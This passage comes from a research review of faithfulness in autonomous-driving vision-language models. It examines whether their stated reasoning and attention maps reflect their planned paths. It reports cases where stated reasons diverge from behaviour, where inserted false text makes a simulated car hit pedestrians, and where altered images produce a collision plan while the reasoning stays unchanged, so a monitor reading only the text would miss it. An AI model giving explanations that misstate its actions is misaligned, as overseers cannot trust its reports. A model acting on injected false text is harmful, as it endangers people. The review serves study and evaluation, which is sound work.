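But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning was to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. Without the truck in the images, its stated reasoning was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues give this example but no rate, so the mismatch could be common or rare.

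If a model braked because other cars were braking but cited a pedestrian as the reason, erasing the pedestrian would change its stated reasoning, but the car would still brake. To find the actual cause, the experimenter would have to erase other things too, including objects the model never mentioned.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues changed nothing and compared the direction stated in a model's reasoning with the direction of its planned path. For every scene in which the reasoning specified a move left or right, they checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, or 93 percent, and in 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes, or 46 percent, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, where choosing a side at random would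 match about half the time.

This ranking is the reverse of the one from the text edits. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most consistently when an edit changed the meaning of its text, but its path matched its stated direction no better than chance. AutoVLA nearly always went the way it said, although it reacted little to most changes of meaning. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left. If its text and path both follow that instruction, they will agree even if neither affects the other.

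The low scores for the Alpamayo models may partly reflect the shape of the road. Their texts often describe a nudge, a small sideways movement within the lane, while the test measures where the car ends up relative to a straight line from its starting position. On a bend of radius *R*, a car that stays in its lane for a distance *L* moves sideways from that line by about

*L*² / (2*R*).

A car that travels 64 metres on a bend with a radius of 500 metres ends about 4.1 metres to one side of its original heading. A one-metre nudge the other way would not change the side on which it ends, so the test would record a contradiction even if the car followed the stated reasoning exactly. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a real case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated action was a nudge to the left. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right, but the lane was bending right and the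 path moved left within it.

If bends usually decided which side the path ended on, and were unrelated to the direction of the nudge, a model that always did what it stated would score about 50 percent, and so would a model whose statements were unrelated to its path. The test cannot distinguish between these two models, so the 84 apparent contradictions may not all be failures.

The median endpoints give some evidence, though also weak, that bends in the road don't explain everything. Left and right bends should partly cancel out across many scenes, so one-metre nudges would put the median "left" endpoint about two metres to the left of the median "right" one. For Alpamayo 1.5, the medians differed by one centimetre. However, if the endpoints had a standard deviation of 10 metres, chance alone could easily shift the difference between the medians by two metres. A car that nudges around a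 truck and then returns to the middle of its lane would also show no difference at its endpoint.

For AutoVLA, the typical "left" and "right" endpoints were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements described turns. This method detects turns much more easily than nudges, so the comparison between the models may reflect which manoeuvres each one tends to describe as much as how reliably its driving matches its statements.

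### When ORION's text and actions agree

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement and influence separately in the CARLA simulator, using ORION and the two Alpamayo models. Each scene had one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a traffic light. Three language models classified the stated reasoning as speeding up, holding speed or slowing down, while software classified the speed that the planner requested. Both classifications allowed for ambiguity, and any overlap counted as agreement.

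ORION scored between 74 and 100 percent, depending on the type of scene and the distance to the important feature. The Alpamayo models did well when the feature was far away but much worse at closer range. At 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 13 percent. Much of the disagreement came from timing, because the Alpamayo models slowed early and were already crawling while their text still described slowing down. This cautious approach lowered their scores.

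ORION's text was often inaccurate despite its high agreement. When a pedestrian was in its lane, it described nonexistent objects in 50 to 72 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 21 percent for the Alpamayo models. It also contradicted itself in 14 percent of the texts the researchers checked by hand.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for text that would make ORION brake on an empty street. Descriptions of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light did not work. They had more success with a text that ORION itself had written while braking, even though that text recommended keeping speed and following the lane. They tried several variations and measured how each changed the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds.

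| Text given to ORION | Average change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", three times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

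Shuffling the words into nonsense did not remove the effect. Repeating a single word 150 times in each answer nearly doubled it, shortening the planned distance by 3.7 metres. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the pedestrian text throughout a closed-loop run, the simulated car averaged 8.2 metres a second, compared with 6.5 with its own text. The text affected the path through its length and particular words, not through the instructions it contained.

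ORION's text and path therefore often match because both respond to the same images. An unfamiliar simulator is unlikely to explain this result, since ORION was trained on data from CARLA.

### When Alpamayo 1.5 believes the road is blocked

Inserted text changed Alpamayo 1.5's planned path in the expected direction. On the same empty street, text about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, and text about a stationary car in the lane shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effects on Alpamayo-R1 were in the same directions, but the two braking texts shortened its path by less than 0.1 metres.

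These small changes added up when the car followed the plans. With the stationary-car text inserted at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 metres). With the pedestrian text, it was 14.9 metres behind. A car with a constant extra deceleration *b* falls *bt*²/2 behind after *t* seconds, so 20.1 metres corresponds to about 1.2 metres per second squared, which is noticeable but gentle braking.

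The text slowed the car more in closed-loop driving than in single plans. After two seconds the car was 2.1 metres behind, about five times the 0.39 metres that the text removed from an average two-second plan. One likely reason is that the first small slowdown becomes part of the next input, and a model that tends to continue its recent motion will then slow further. A false sentence could therefore do more harm over several seconds than an evaluator would expect from a single plan.

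The text also influenced the driving when the model made its own mistakes. On a quiet suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 often got stuck while describing speed bumps and animals that were not there, and it did not finish any of its four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, it finished every time.

They then put real obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting the statement that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

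Nguyen and colleagues suggest that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually less prominent. The different results for pedestrians and the stopped car fit this explanation, but a pedestrian differs from a car in more than size. The difference between four crashes and three is too small to show that the pedestrian's position mattered.

These tests also show that changing only one input can be misleading. For a stopped car, either the images or the text alone could make the model slow down. It slowed on an empty road when the text falsely reported a stopped car, and it slowed for a real one when the text falsely said the road was clear. An experimenter who ran only the second test would see no effect from the text and might wrongly conclude that it never matters. Testing all four combinations of obstacle or no obstacle in the images and in the text avoids this mistake.

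A weak response to edited text can be appropriate. If a pedestrian is plainly visible, the car should ignore a false statement that the road is clear. But if a model ignores its text whenever it conflicts with the camera images, engineers have less reason to treat that text as an explanation of what the car does. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. A car could reduce the danger of acting on false text by checking its reasoning for invented or missing objects before using it to plan.

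### Weakly coupled or strongly causal?

The two studies agree more in their results than in their conclusions. Both found that ORION's path does not follow the meaning of its text and that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than Alpamayo-R1. But Manalu and colleagues conclude that driving models' reasoning is weakly coupled to their behaviour, while Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning strongly causal.

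A rough calculation helps to compare the size of the effects. Under constant extra braking, the shortfall grows with the square of time. The 0.39 metres that Nguyen and colleagues measured at two seconds would become

0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² ≈ 4.0 metres

at 6.4 seconds. In Manalu and colleagues' study, the largest average effect on the final point of Alpamayo 1.5's path was 2.1 metres. The comparison is imperfect, because some of their edits concerned steering, and they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. Still, the two estimates differ by a factor of about two.

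The verdicts differ more because each study scaled the effect differently. Manalu and colleagues divided it by the response to blanked cameras, which is an extreme disruption. Nguyen and colleagues reported Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by its standard deviation. The change of 0.39 metres was fairly consistent from one moment to the next, so it gave a *d* of about 1, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. A consistent effect can still be much smaller than the effect of the images.

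The test setting probably explains much of the remaining difference. Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on real camera footage like their training data. Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA because of licensing restrictions, and its images were unfamiliar to these models. A model that struggles to interpret the images may rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper bounds, and crashes into pedestrians might be less frequent with realistic images. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold with such images, although Manalu and colleagues' distances cannot confirm this.

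The controls also ruled out different errors. Nguyen and colleagues reinserted each model's own text and found essentially no change in the path, so the insertion process did not move it. Unlike a paraphrase, this control cannot measure the effect of an unimportant change in wording. Their strongest evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the text's meaning is that text about braking shortened the path and text about accelerating lengthened it.

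### Reasons supplied by people

People may also want to give a car reasons and have it act on them. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three general-purpose models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Its scenario was based on a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist for a long time because double solid lines made overtaking illegal. Most automated-driving experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking in this situation. The models received a still image and a description of the scene, and chose whether to overtake or stay behind.

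GPT-4.1 stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs when the prompt contained no human reasons. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, obeying the rules, efficiency and comfort, along with principles for weighing them. With these additions, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, never overtook with the reasons alone and overtook in only 8 runs with step-by-step reasoning.

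Suryana and colleagues next added an oncoming vehicle and varied the circumstances. They estimated with a statistical model that increasing the time to a possible collision from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raised GPT-4.1's probability of overtaking from 12 to 74 percent. A vehicle waiting behind raised it from 12 to 35 percent. But a passenger in a hurry lowered it to 6 percent, and a longer wait behind the cyclist made no clear difference, even though the prompt included efficiency and comfort among its reasons.

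Asking for a short explanation had an even stronger effect, cutting the probability to 0.2 percent. When there was no other traffic, the same request raised the overtaking rate from 77 to 97 percent. The requested length of an explanation should not affect the decision to pass a cyclist, so this is a serious weakness.

The added text clearly changed what GPT-4.1 chose, but the reason is less clear. The prompt always contained either all 13 kinds of reasons or none, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. It also had no control text of similar length. AutoVLA's reaction to filler shows why such a control is useful. Suryana and colleagues also selected the prompt that best reproduced the experts' choice, so its agreement with the experts partly results from that selection. They do not claim to have shown that the reasons caused the decisions.

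A model could respond perfectly to reasons people supply and still give unfaithful explanations of its own decisions. Similarly, a driver can follow a passenger's instructions and still give a false account of why they later braked. Supplying reasons tests whether people can influence the model's decision. Evaluators can test whether the model's own reasoning influences the decision by editing that reasoning.

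Models that produce trajectories also struggle to use facts given in words. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested how driving VLAs plan for imagined changes, such as a person stepping onto a crosswalk. Most either overreacted or planned almost as if nothing had changed. Across models, accuracy on causal questions did not correlate with trajectory accuracy.

### What a reader can predict from the text

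Text can help someone predict what a car will do even if it does not cause the car to do it, just as a barometer helps predict the weather without causing it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, measured how useful Alpamayo 1.5's sentences are for prediction. They gave each sentence to a separate language model, without the images, the path or the car's speed, and asked it to predict whether the planned path would stop the car within 6.4 seconds.

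The reader correctly predicted whether the car would stop or keep moving in 84.3 percent of 1,181 clips. That is 8.8 percentage points better than always predicting that the car would keep moving, which would have been right in 75.5 percent. The car stopped in 64 percent of the clips where the reader predicted a stop, and in only 6 percent of those where the reader predicted it would keep moving.

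Much of this information was also available from the car's initial speed. Feng and colleagues compared the text with the initial speed using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stopping clip gets a higher stopping score than a randomly chosen clip in which the car keeps moving. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The text scored 0.882 and the initial speed alone scored 0.820. They did not combine the two in this comparison, so it does not show how much adding the text would improve a monitor that already uses the speed.

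The sentences also left out much of what distinguished one clip from another. The 1,181 clips contained only 258 different sentences, and 36.9 percent of clips shared a sentence with a clip that had the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips in which the planned distance ranged from 10 to 208 metres.

Feng and colleagues present the 36.9 percent figure as a measure of how much the sentence leaves unspecified. It is not the share of sentences that were wrong. For example, a car can keep its distance in slow traffic or at motorway speed. Nineteen of the clips with the sentence "Stop for the red traffic light" ended with the car moving, but in all of them it had started at rest and could have set off when the light changed.

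The car's plan can also change while its stated reasoning stays the same. Feng and colleagues found that deliberately altered images could turn Alpamayo 1.5's safe plan into one with a collision without changing a word of its reasoning. A monitor that checked only the reasoning would not have detected the change.

### How far agreement can be trusted

Agreement between a model's text and its plan, such as when both call for a stop, does not show that the text influenced the plan. ORION's text matched its actions very well, yet inserting text about stopping made it drive faster. Agreement over many ordinary drives may still be enough to make the text a useful forecast.

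Disagreement between the text and the path is more informative about an individual case than agreement is. If the text describes stopping and the path accelerates through the crosswalk, the text misdescribes the plan, whatever the cause. But an evaluator first has to interpret the path correctly, accounting for the road's shape, the car's current speed and when the manoeuvre should happen. Even a real mismatch does not prove that the text has no influence on the path, as Alpamayo 1.5's response to inserted text shows.

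Editing the text can show that it affects the car's path, but most edits so far have changed the decision and the reason together. When Alpamayo 1.5 received a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian, it may have responded only to the word "stop". The sentences about a pedestrian and a stationary car had similar effects on its short-term plan, as they would if the plan depended mostly on the decision. To test the reason separately, an experimenter could keep the instruction to stop but move the pedestrian in the text from the lane to behind a fence. If the car braked just as hard, the word "stop" would be affecting its path but the reason would not.

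## Does attention show what the model used?

Editing a sentence can show whether a model's words affect its planned path, but not which parts of the image affect it. An attention map may help identify those parts. For example, a map that is brightest over a pedestrian when the car plans to brake can suggest that the model is braking for the pedestrian. The strength of this evidence depends partly on where the map came from, because researchers use "attention" for at least three different things.

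### Weights, saliency maps and answers

An engineer can record a transformer's attention weights while the model runs, but has to decide which weights to average to turn them into a heat map. A model with 28 layers and 28 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) per layer produces 784 sets of weights for every token it generates, and averaging over different layers and heads can give very different maps.

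Attention weights show how the model mixed information from other tokens at one step, but how much each token contributed also depends on the length of its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.006. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.05, about eight times as long, although it would look one-twelfth as important on a heat map of the weights. Image patches also exchange information with each other before the language model processes them, so a high weight on a patch of sky may reflect information from other parts of the image.

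Saliency methods produce a heat map by a separate calculation after the model has run. The simplest method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If *y* is the network's score for braking and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the saliency of that pixel is |∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ|. This works even for networks without an attention mechanism. But a network's output can depend on an object without being sensitive to tiny changes in its pixels. If the braking score is already near its maximum, the saliency can be close to zero even over the pedestrian that caused the high score.

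An evaluator can also ask the model where it looked, or where it would look. The model names an object or a camera, or lists coordinates that software can draw as a heat map. This answer is generated text, so it can be as unfaithful as any other stated reason. It shows what the model can describe about a scene, which may differ from what it used to plan a path.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

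In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied small recurrent networks with one attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The attention weights mostly agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of each network fixed and often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two very different sets of weights fit the same prediction, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

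Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that weights chosen separately for each text after training do not belong to any model that could have been trained. They also found that the original weights helped a simpler model that processed each word in isolation, so the weights contained information about which words mattered. On some of the datasets, a network that gave every word equal weight did about as well as one with learned weights, so the learned weights could explain little there. Their reply still allows attention to count as evidence, provided that it is tested in the model concerned.

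A year earlier, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had raised a similar challenge to saliency maps. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, starting from the output and working down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even after the higher layers had become random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the borders of objects without any training, so a sharp outline around a pedestrian does not prove that the network recognised one.

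Medical researchers have run such checks on maps that doctors might rely on. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Every method failed at least one check, such as whether the map changed when the researchers randomized the network's parameters, or whether two similarly trained networks gave similar maps. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues found that seven methods all located disease less accurately than radiologists did. But saliency maps have also helped to expose shortcuts. Alex DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained to detect COVID-19 often highlighted text markers and the edges of the X-ray. The same networks did much worse on images from other hospitals, which confirmed the suspicion that they relied on shortcuts.

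### Patches that attract attention regardless of the question

Attention weights add up to one, so a transformer has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Language models learn to put much of it on a few tokens with little meaning, often at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, the same image patches received high attention weights whether the model was processing the word "knife" or the word "cup". Most of these patches lay in the background. Blocking the text tokens from attending to them had little effect, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches reduced performance much more.

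*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such patches are in ten newer VLMs. The study used questions about a small object in a large picture, and counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the object's box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received between 24 and 81 percent of the attention within the image in seven models, and at most 12 percent in the other three. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder, since sinks received 2 percent in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B, which share an encoder but have different language models.

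A patch becomes an attention sink when its key vector points in the same direction as the key of the language model's own sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues showed this by giving that key to eight random patches, which then drew 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image. They also moved the sinks' keys towards those of ordinary patches. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this edit raised how often the most-attended patch was on the object in question from 0 to 47 percent, yet 99 percent of the model's answers stayed the same.

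An evaluator would conclude from the first map that the model was attending to the wrong place, and often from the second that it was attending to the right one, although the model behaved almost identically. Jain and Wallace's argument therefore applies to a modern VLM. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply does too, because the cleaned map was useful. When the model became uncertain, the researchers cropped the most-attended region and showed it to the model again, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points on tests of fine detail.

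Deleting the brightest spots, or sinks, from an attention map is not always safe, because the model may use information from them. In Google's Gemma-4 models, the sinks carry value vectors of ordinary size, so the model takes information from them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) also argues that sinks that originate in the vision encoder play a crucial role in VLMs. An engineer who wants to clean a driving model's attention map therefore has to check whether removing the sinks changes that model's planned path.

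### Low attention to the image

VLMs often appear to pay little attention to images, but the size of the effect depends on whether researchers measure attention per token or in total. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token. But the image had so many tokens that together they still received 54 percent of the attention.

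The ratio can also change when the input contains the same information. When Wu, Tang and colleagues repeated the audio tokens in a speech model's input ten times, the ratio in favour of text rose from 1.2 to 8.7. Similarly, a driving model that uses more tokens for each camera frame could show less attention per patch without relying on its cameras any less.

They then tested whether models attend most to images when the answer depends on them. They sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B by the ratio and removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30 to 10 percent in the fifth of questions where attention had favoured text most, and rose from 15 to 20 percent in the fifth where it had favoured text least. So the image seemed to matter most where it received the least attention relative to text. The evidence is thin, though, because each group may have contained only 20 questions, which would explain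 why the accuracies are all multiples of five percent.

### Blocking attention and measuring the effect

A more direct test, called attention knockout, is to prevent one group of tokens from attending to another and see what the model can no longer do. Before the model computes its attention weights, researchers set the matching scores for the chosen connections to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) = 0, those weights become zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one.

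Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used knockout to test when a model needs its image. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects. When the model answered immediately, cutting its access to the image after it had processed the question did not reduce its accuracy. When it reasoned in words first, the same cut reduced accuracy. Delaying the cut until the model had written 32 tokens reduced the loss by about a third, and after 64 tokens the loss was small. If the prompt already listed the colours the model needed, the cut caused no loss at any point.

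A driving model could work the same way. Once it has written that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, it may be able to plan from that sentence with very little attention to the camera images. The plan can therefore depend on what the cameras showed even when attention to the images is low during planning.

Visual information can also reach the answer through the question's tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests for this on Qwen3-VL-4B. The first test ran the model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, and copied the internal states of the question's tokens from one run into the other. If the answer changed to match the copied states, the model was taking its visual information from the question's tokens; otherwise, it was taking that information directly from the image. The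 second test was knockout. The table gives the results for photographs.

| Task | Main source of the answer in the copying test | Accuracy change when the answer cannot attend to the image | Accuracy change when the question cannot attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Image (97%) | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects | Question tokens (91%) | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
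| Position of one object in the picture | Question tokens (90%) | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

For naming objects, the copying test showed that the model normally takes the answer straight from the image, but blocking that route did no harm because the same information was also available in the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues conclude that knockout can reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a similar problem with text. Even when an answer was blocked from attending to the question, the question's content still reached it through the tokens in between. A change in the output after a knockout therefore shows that the connection mattered, but the absence of a change may only mean that the model used another route.

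### A fifth of the attention

DriveMind, the dataset that Song and colleagues built from recorded drives, is the source of the most detailed attention measurements on a driving VLM in this debate. Song and colleagues wanted to know how much attention the model pays to its own reasoning while it writes the path. For each earlier token *j*, they added up the attention it received from every token *i* of the plan *P*, and averaged over the *H* heads of a layer:

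*A*ⱼ = (1/*H*) Σᵢ∈P Σₕ *a*ₕ(*i*, *j*).

Here *a*ₕ(*i*, *j*) is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* in head *h*. The share of a source *M*, such as the reasoning, is its total divided by the total for all sources:

share(*M*) = Σⱼ∈M *A*ⱼ / Σⱼ *A*ⱼ.

Suppose a plan has two tokens and the layer has two heads. The first token's attention weights on the reasoning are 0.3 and 0.2 in the two heads, and the second token's are 0.1 and 0.2. The four weights add up to 0.8, which is 0.4 after dividing by the two heads. The two plan tokens have a total attention of 2, so the reasoning's share is 0.4 out of 2, or 20 percent.

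The measurements come from the full model after reinforcement learning. The last row of the table is the total minus the named sources.

| Share of attention (%) | Writing the reasoning: early layer | Middle | Final | Writing the plan: early layer | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 2.9 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Car's motion and route | 3.7 | 5.3 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 27.0 |
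| Stated reasoning | – | – | – | 17.1 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Other text | 93.4 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 68.9 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

The model's reasoning received more than ten times as much attention as the images, yet a version trained without any reasoning drove just as well. This suggests that attention doesn't measure importance. Song and colleagues treat it as if it does when they conclude from the images' 1.8 percent share of attention that the model barely needs vision for planning, and from the 27 percent share for motion and route that it relies on those instead.

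The two findings can both be true. The model may attend to its reasoning while writing the plan but take little from it, for instance because the reasoning repeats what the text about the car's motion already contains. Or the full model may use its reasoning, while the version trained without it learned to plan in other ways. The attention shares cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also don't rule out that the camera images affect the plan indirectly, through the reasoning, since the model gave the images 11.5 percent of its final-layer attention while writing the reasoning and then gave the reasoning 19.4 percent while writing the plan.

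The shares also depend on what the analyst includes. More than half of the final-layer attention went to other text, which the published table does not break down. Some of it probably went to an attention sink. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that a single text token took about half of the question's attention in InternVL3-8B, whose language model, like that of DriveMind's planner, is from the Qwen2.5 family. Excluding the other text would double the reasoning's share to 40 percent and raise the images' share to 3.8 percent. The table also gives no token counts, so it is unclear whether the reasoning received more or less attention than its length would predict.

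The strongest evidence that this model relies on the car's past motion is still the test in which mirroring the history reversed the plan. The 27 percent figure is consistent with that result and would have been a good reason to run the test. A comparable test of the reasoning would replace the stored keys and values of the finished model's reasoning with those from a different scene and measure how far the path moved.

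### Maps that passed a test

Attention sometimes identifies what a model uses. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a planner that receives a grid of 1,530 cells covering three camera views. Each cell combines features from a VLM with features from a second network that estimates the scene's three-dimensional structure. A small three-layer transformer attends to the cells and outputs the path without generating text.

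The team replaced the 5 percent of cells with the most attention with the average cell for the same camera, which moved the path by an average of 0.717 metres. Replacing the same number of random cells moved it by 0.066 metres, and replacing the least-attended cells moved it by less than a millimetre. The planner also attended more to the front-left camera when the route went left and to the front-right camera when it went right.

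The test covered only 12 scenes, and a moved path is not necessarily worse. Much of the attention was on the road along the intended route, so the result does not show whether the planner would respond to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A cell's content also comes partly from text about the car's recent motion, which the VLM had already processed together with the images. That text was not essential, since a version trained without it scored almost the same.

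*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a similar result for a general VLM on questions about small details. Hiding the image regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7 percent. This shows that the high-attention regions contained the evidence the questions required. It is less informative about how the model used that evidence, since a person could not answer a question about a hidden object either.

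Both tests compared the attended regions with random ones. Without that comparison, the maps would have been as ambiguous as DriveMind's table. Attention may also be easier to interpret in *VLG-Drive*'s planner than in a VLA, because the planner's three layers draw directly on the grid, whereas a language model passes information between text and image tokens through dozens of layers before it produces a path.

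### Comparing models with human gaze

Some researchers judge a model's attention by whether it matches where people look. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten students as they viewed 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places for ten seconds each. They averaged the students' gaze into one heat map per picture. They then asked GPT-4o for 20 to 25 points where people would look, turned these into a second heat map, and compared the two maps pixel by pixel.

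The average correlation was 0.515, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. This means that one map accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the pictures. Gemini Pro averaged 0.571 and Claude 0.425.

These maps are GPT-4o's predictions of where people look, not a record of what the model itself uses. The researchers prompted it to give priority to faces, vehicles and hazards, and to favour the centre of the picture slightly. They had told the students that they would later choose the pictures they liked most and least, so the students were not looking for hazards. The result is evidence that GPT-4o can roughly predict what catches people's eyes, which could be useful for designing road signs or warnings, but it does not show how the model would decide whether to brake.

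*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compared models' answers with their internal attention weights. The study used 4,887 scenes that some people had searched for an object, such as a bottle, and others had tried to memorise. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B received similar instructions and listed the places they would examine. When Qwen was searching for an object that was present, its answers correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people who were also searching and at 0.15 with that of people memorising the scene. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so Qwen's answers partly reflected where people expect to find the object.

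The models' internal attention matched human gaze less well than their answers did, even though Zhang had used pilot images to choose the layers that matched people best. An evaluator could therefore reach different conclusions about how human-like a model's attention is, depending on whether they ask the model or record its attention weights.

Qwen's answers were also not a record of a search, because the model often decided that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been. People inspect one place after another before deciding that the bottle is missing, and the order in which they looked had almost nothing in common with the order of Qwen's list.

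### What driver-gaze datasets record

Driving researchers have their own gaze datasets. DR(eye)VE recorded where drivers looked on real roads. The Berkeley DeepDrive Attention dataset (BDD-A) recorded people's gaze in a laboratory as they watched dashcam videos of braking events. The videos run from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after it. DADA-2000 recorded the gaze of people watching videos of accidents. Researchers usually turn the gaze data into a heat map for each video frame, and developers score a model by how closely its own map matches the human one.

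*Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (Hamid, Akbar and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a map does not specify which road user or signal the driver was monitoring, or why the driver's attention moved. It also cannot show what the driver noticed in peripheral vision, or which things the driver looked at but did not take in.

A car can drive safely even if its model's attention doesn't match maps of human gaze. People see sharply only in a small area and have to move their eyes to inspect a scene, while a car can process images from several cameras at once. A car that detects a cyclist through its side camera is no less safe if a human driver would have been looking ahead. Human gaze is also an imperfect standard, since drivers who look in the wrong place cause many crashes.

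A close match with human gaze also doesn't show that the model used what its attention map highlights. In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) added a small gaze predictor to a frozen VLM and trained it on 90 examples from BDD-A. Its maps correlated with human gaze (0.60) as closely as those of a model trained on the full dataset. The predictor outputs a map and a description, so a developer could attach one to a driving model without changing how the car drives.

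A high correlation can also hide a fatal omission. Suppose that nine out of ten viewers look at the car ahead and one looks at a child between two parked cars. If the two areas are equally small and do not overlap, a model's map that shows only the car ahead correlates with the human map at about

9 / √(9² + 1²) ≈ 0.99.

The map scores almost perfectly even though it omits the child. A planner that did attend to the child could still get the child's speed wrong or fail to brake.

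Better evidence would link a model's attention to its driving errors. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) comes closer to this by measuring attention to traffic-critical objects rather than similarity to human gaze. Its planner attended to these objects more than an ordinary fine-tuned model did. The training stage that distinguishes the planner also raised its score on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, from 87.1 to 88.2 without reinforcement learning and from 89.1 to 90.4 with it. But the extra training could have improved the driving and the attention separately. To test whether the attention itself helps, researchers would have to vary it in otherwise identical planners and count collisions in closed-loop driving.

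## Do faults in the reasoning predict unsafe driving?

Stated reasoning is easier to check than attention, because anyone can compare a sentence with the scene it describes. Researchers have therefore built tests that grade the reasoning driving models write. These grades could help predict crashes even if the text has no effect on the path the model plans, because a model that fails to detect a cyclist may both write a faulty reason and plan a dangerous path.

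### How researchers grade reasoning

In *DriveLMM-o1*, Ishaq, Lahoud and colleagues (2025) asked ten standard questions about real scenes from nuScenes. GPT-4o drafted an answer to each question and the steps leading to it, and people corrected the drafts for the 4,633 test questions. To grade another model, GPT-4o compares that model's steps with the corrected ones. It scores several things separately, such as whether the model put the most dangerous objects first, followed traffic rules or left out important details. The overall reasoning score is the average of these scores.

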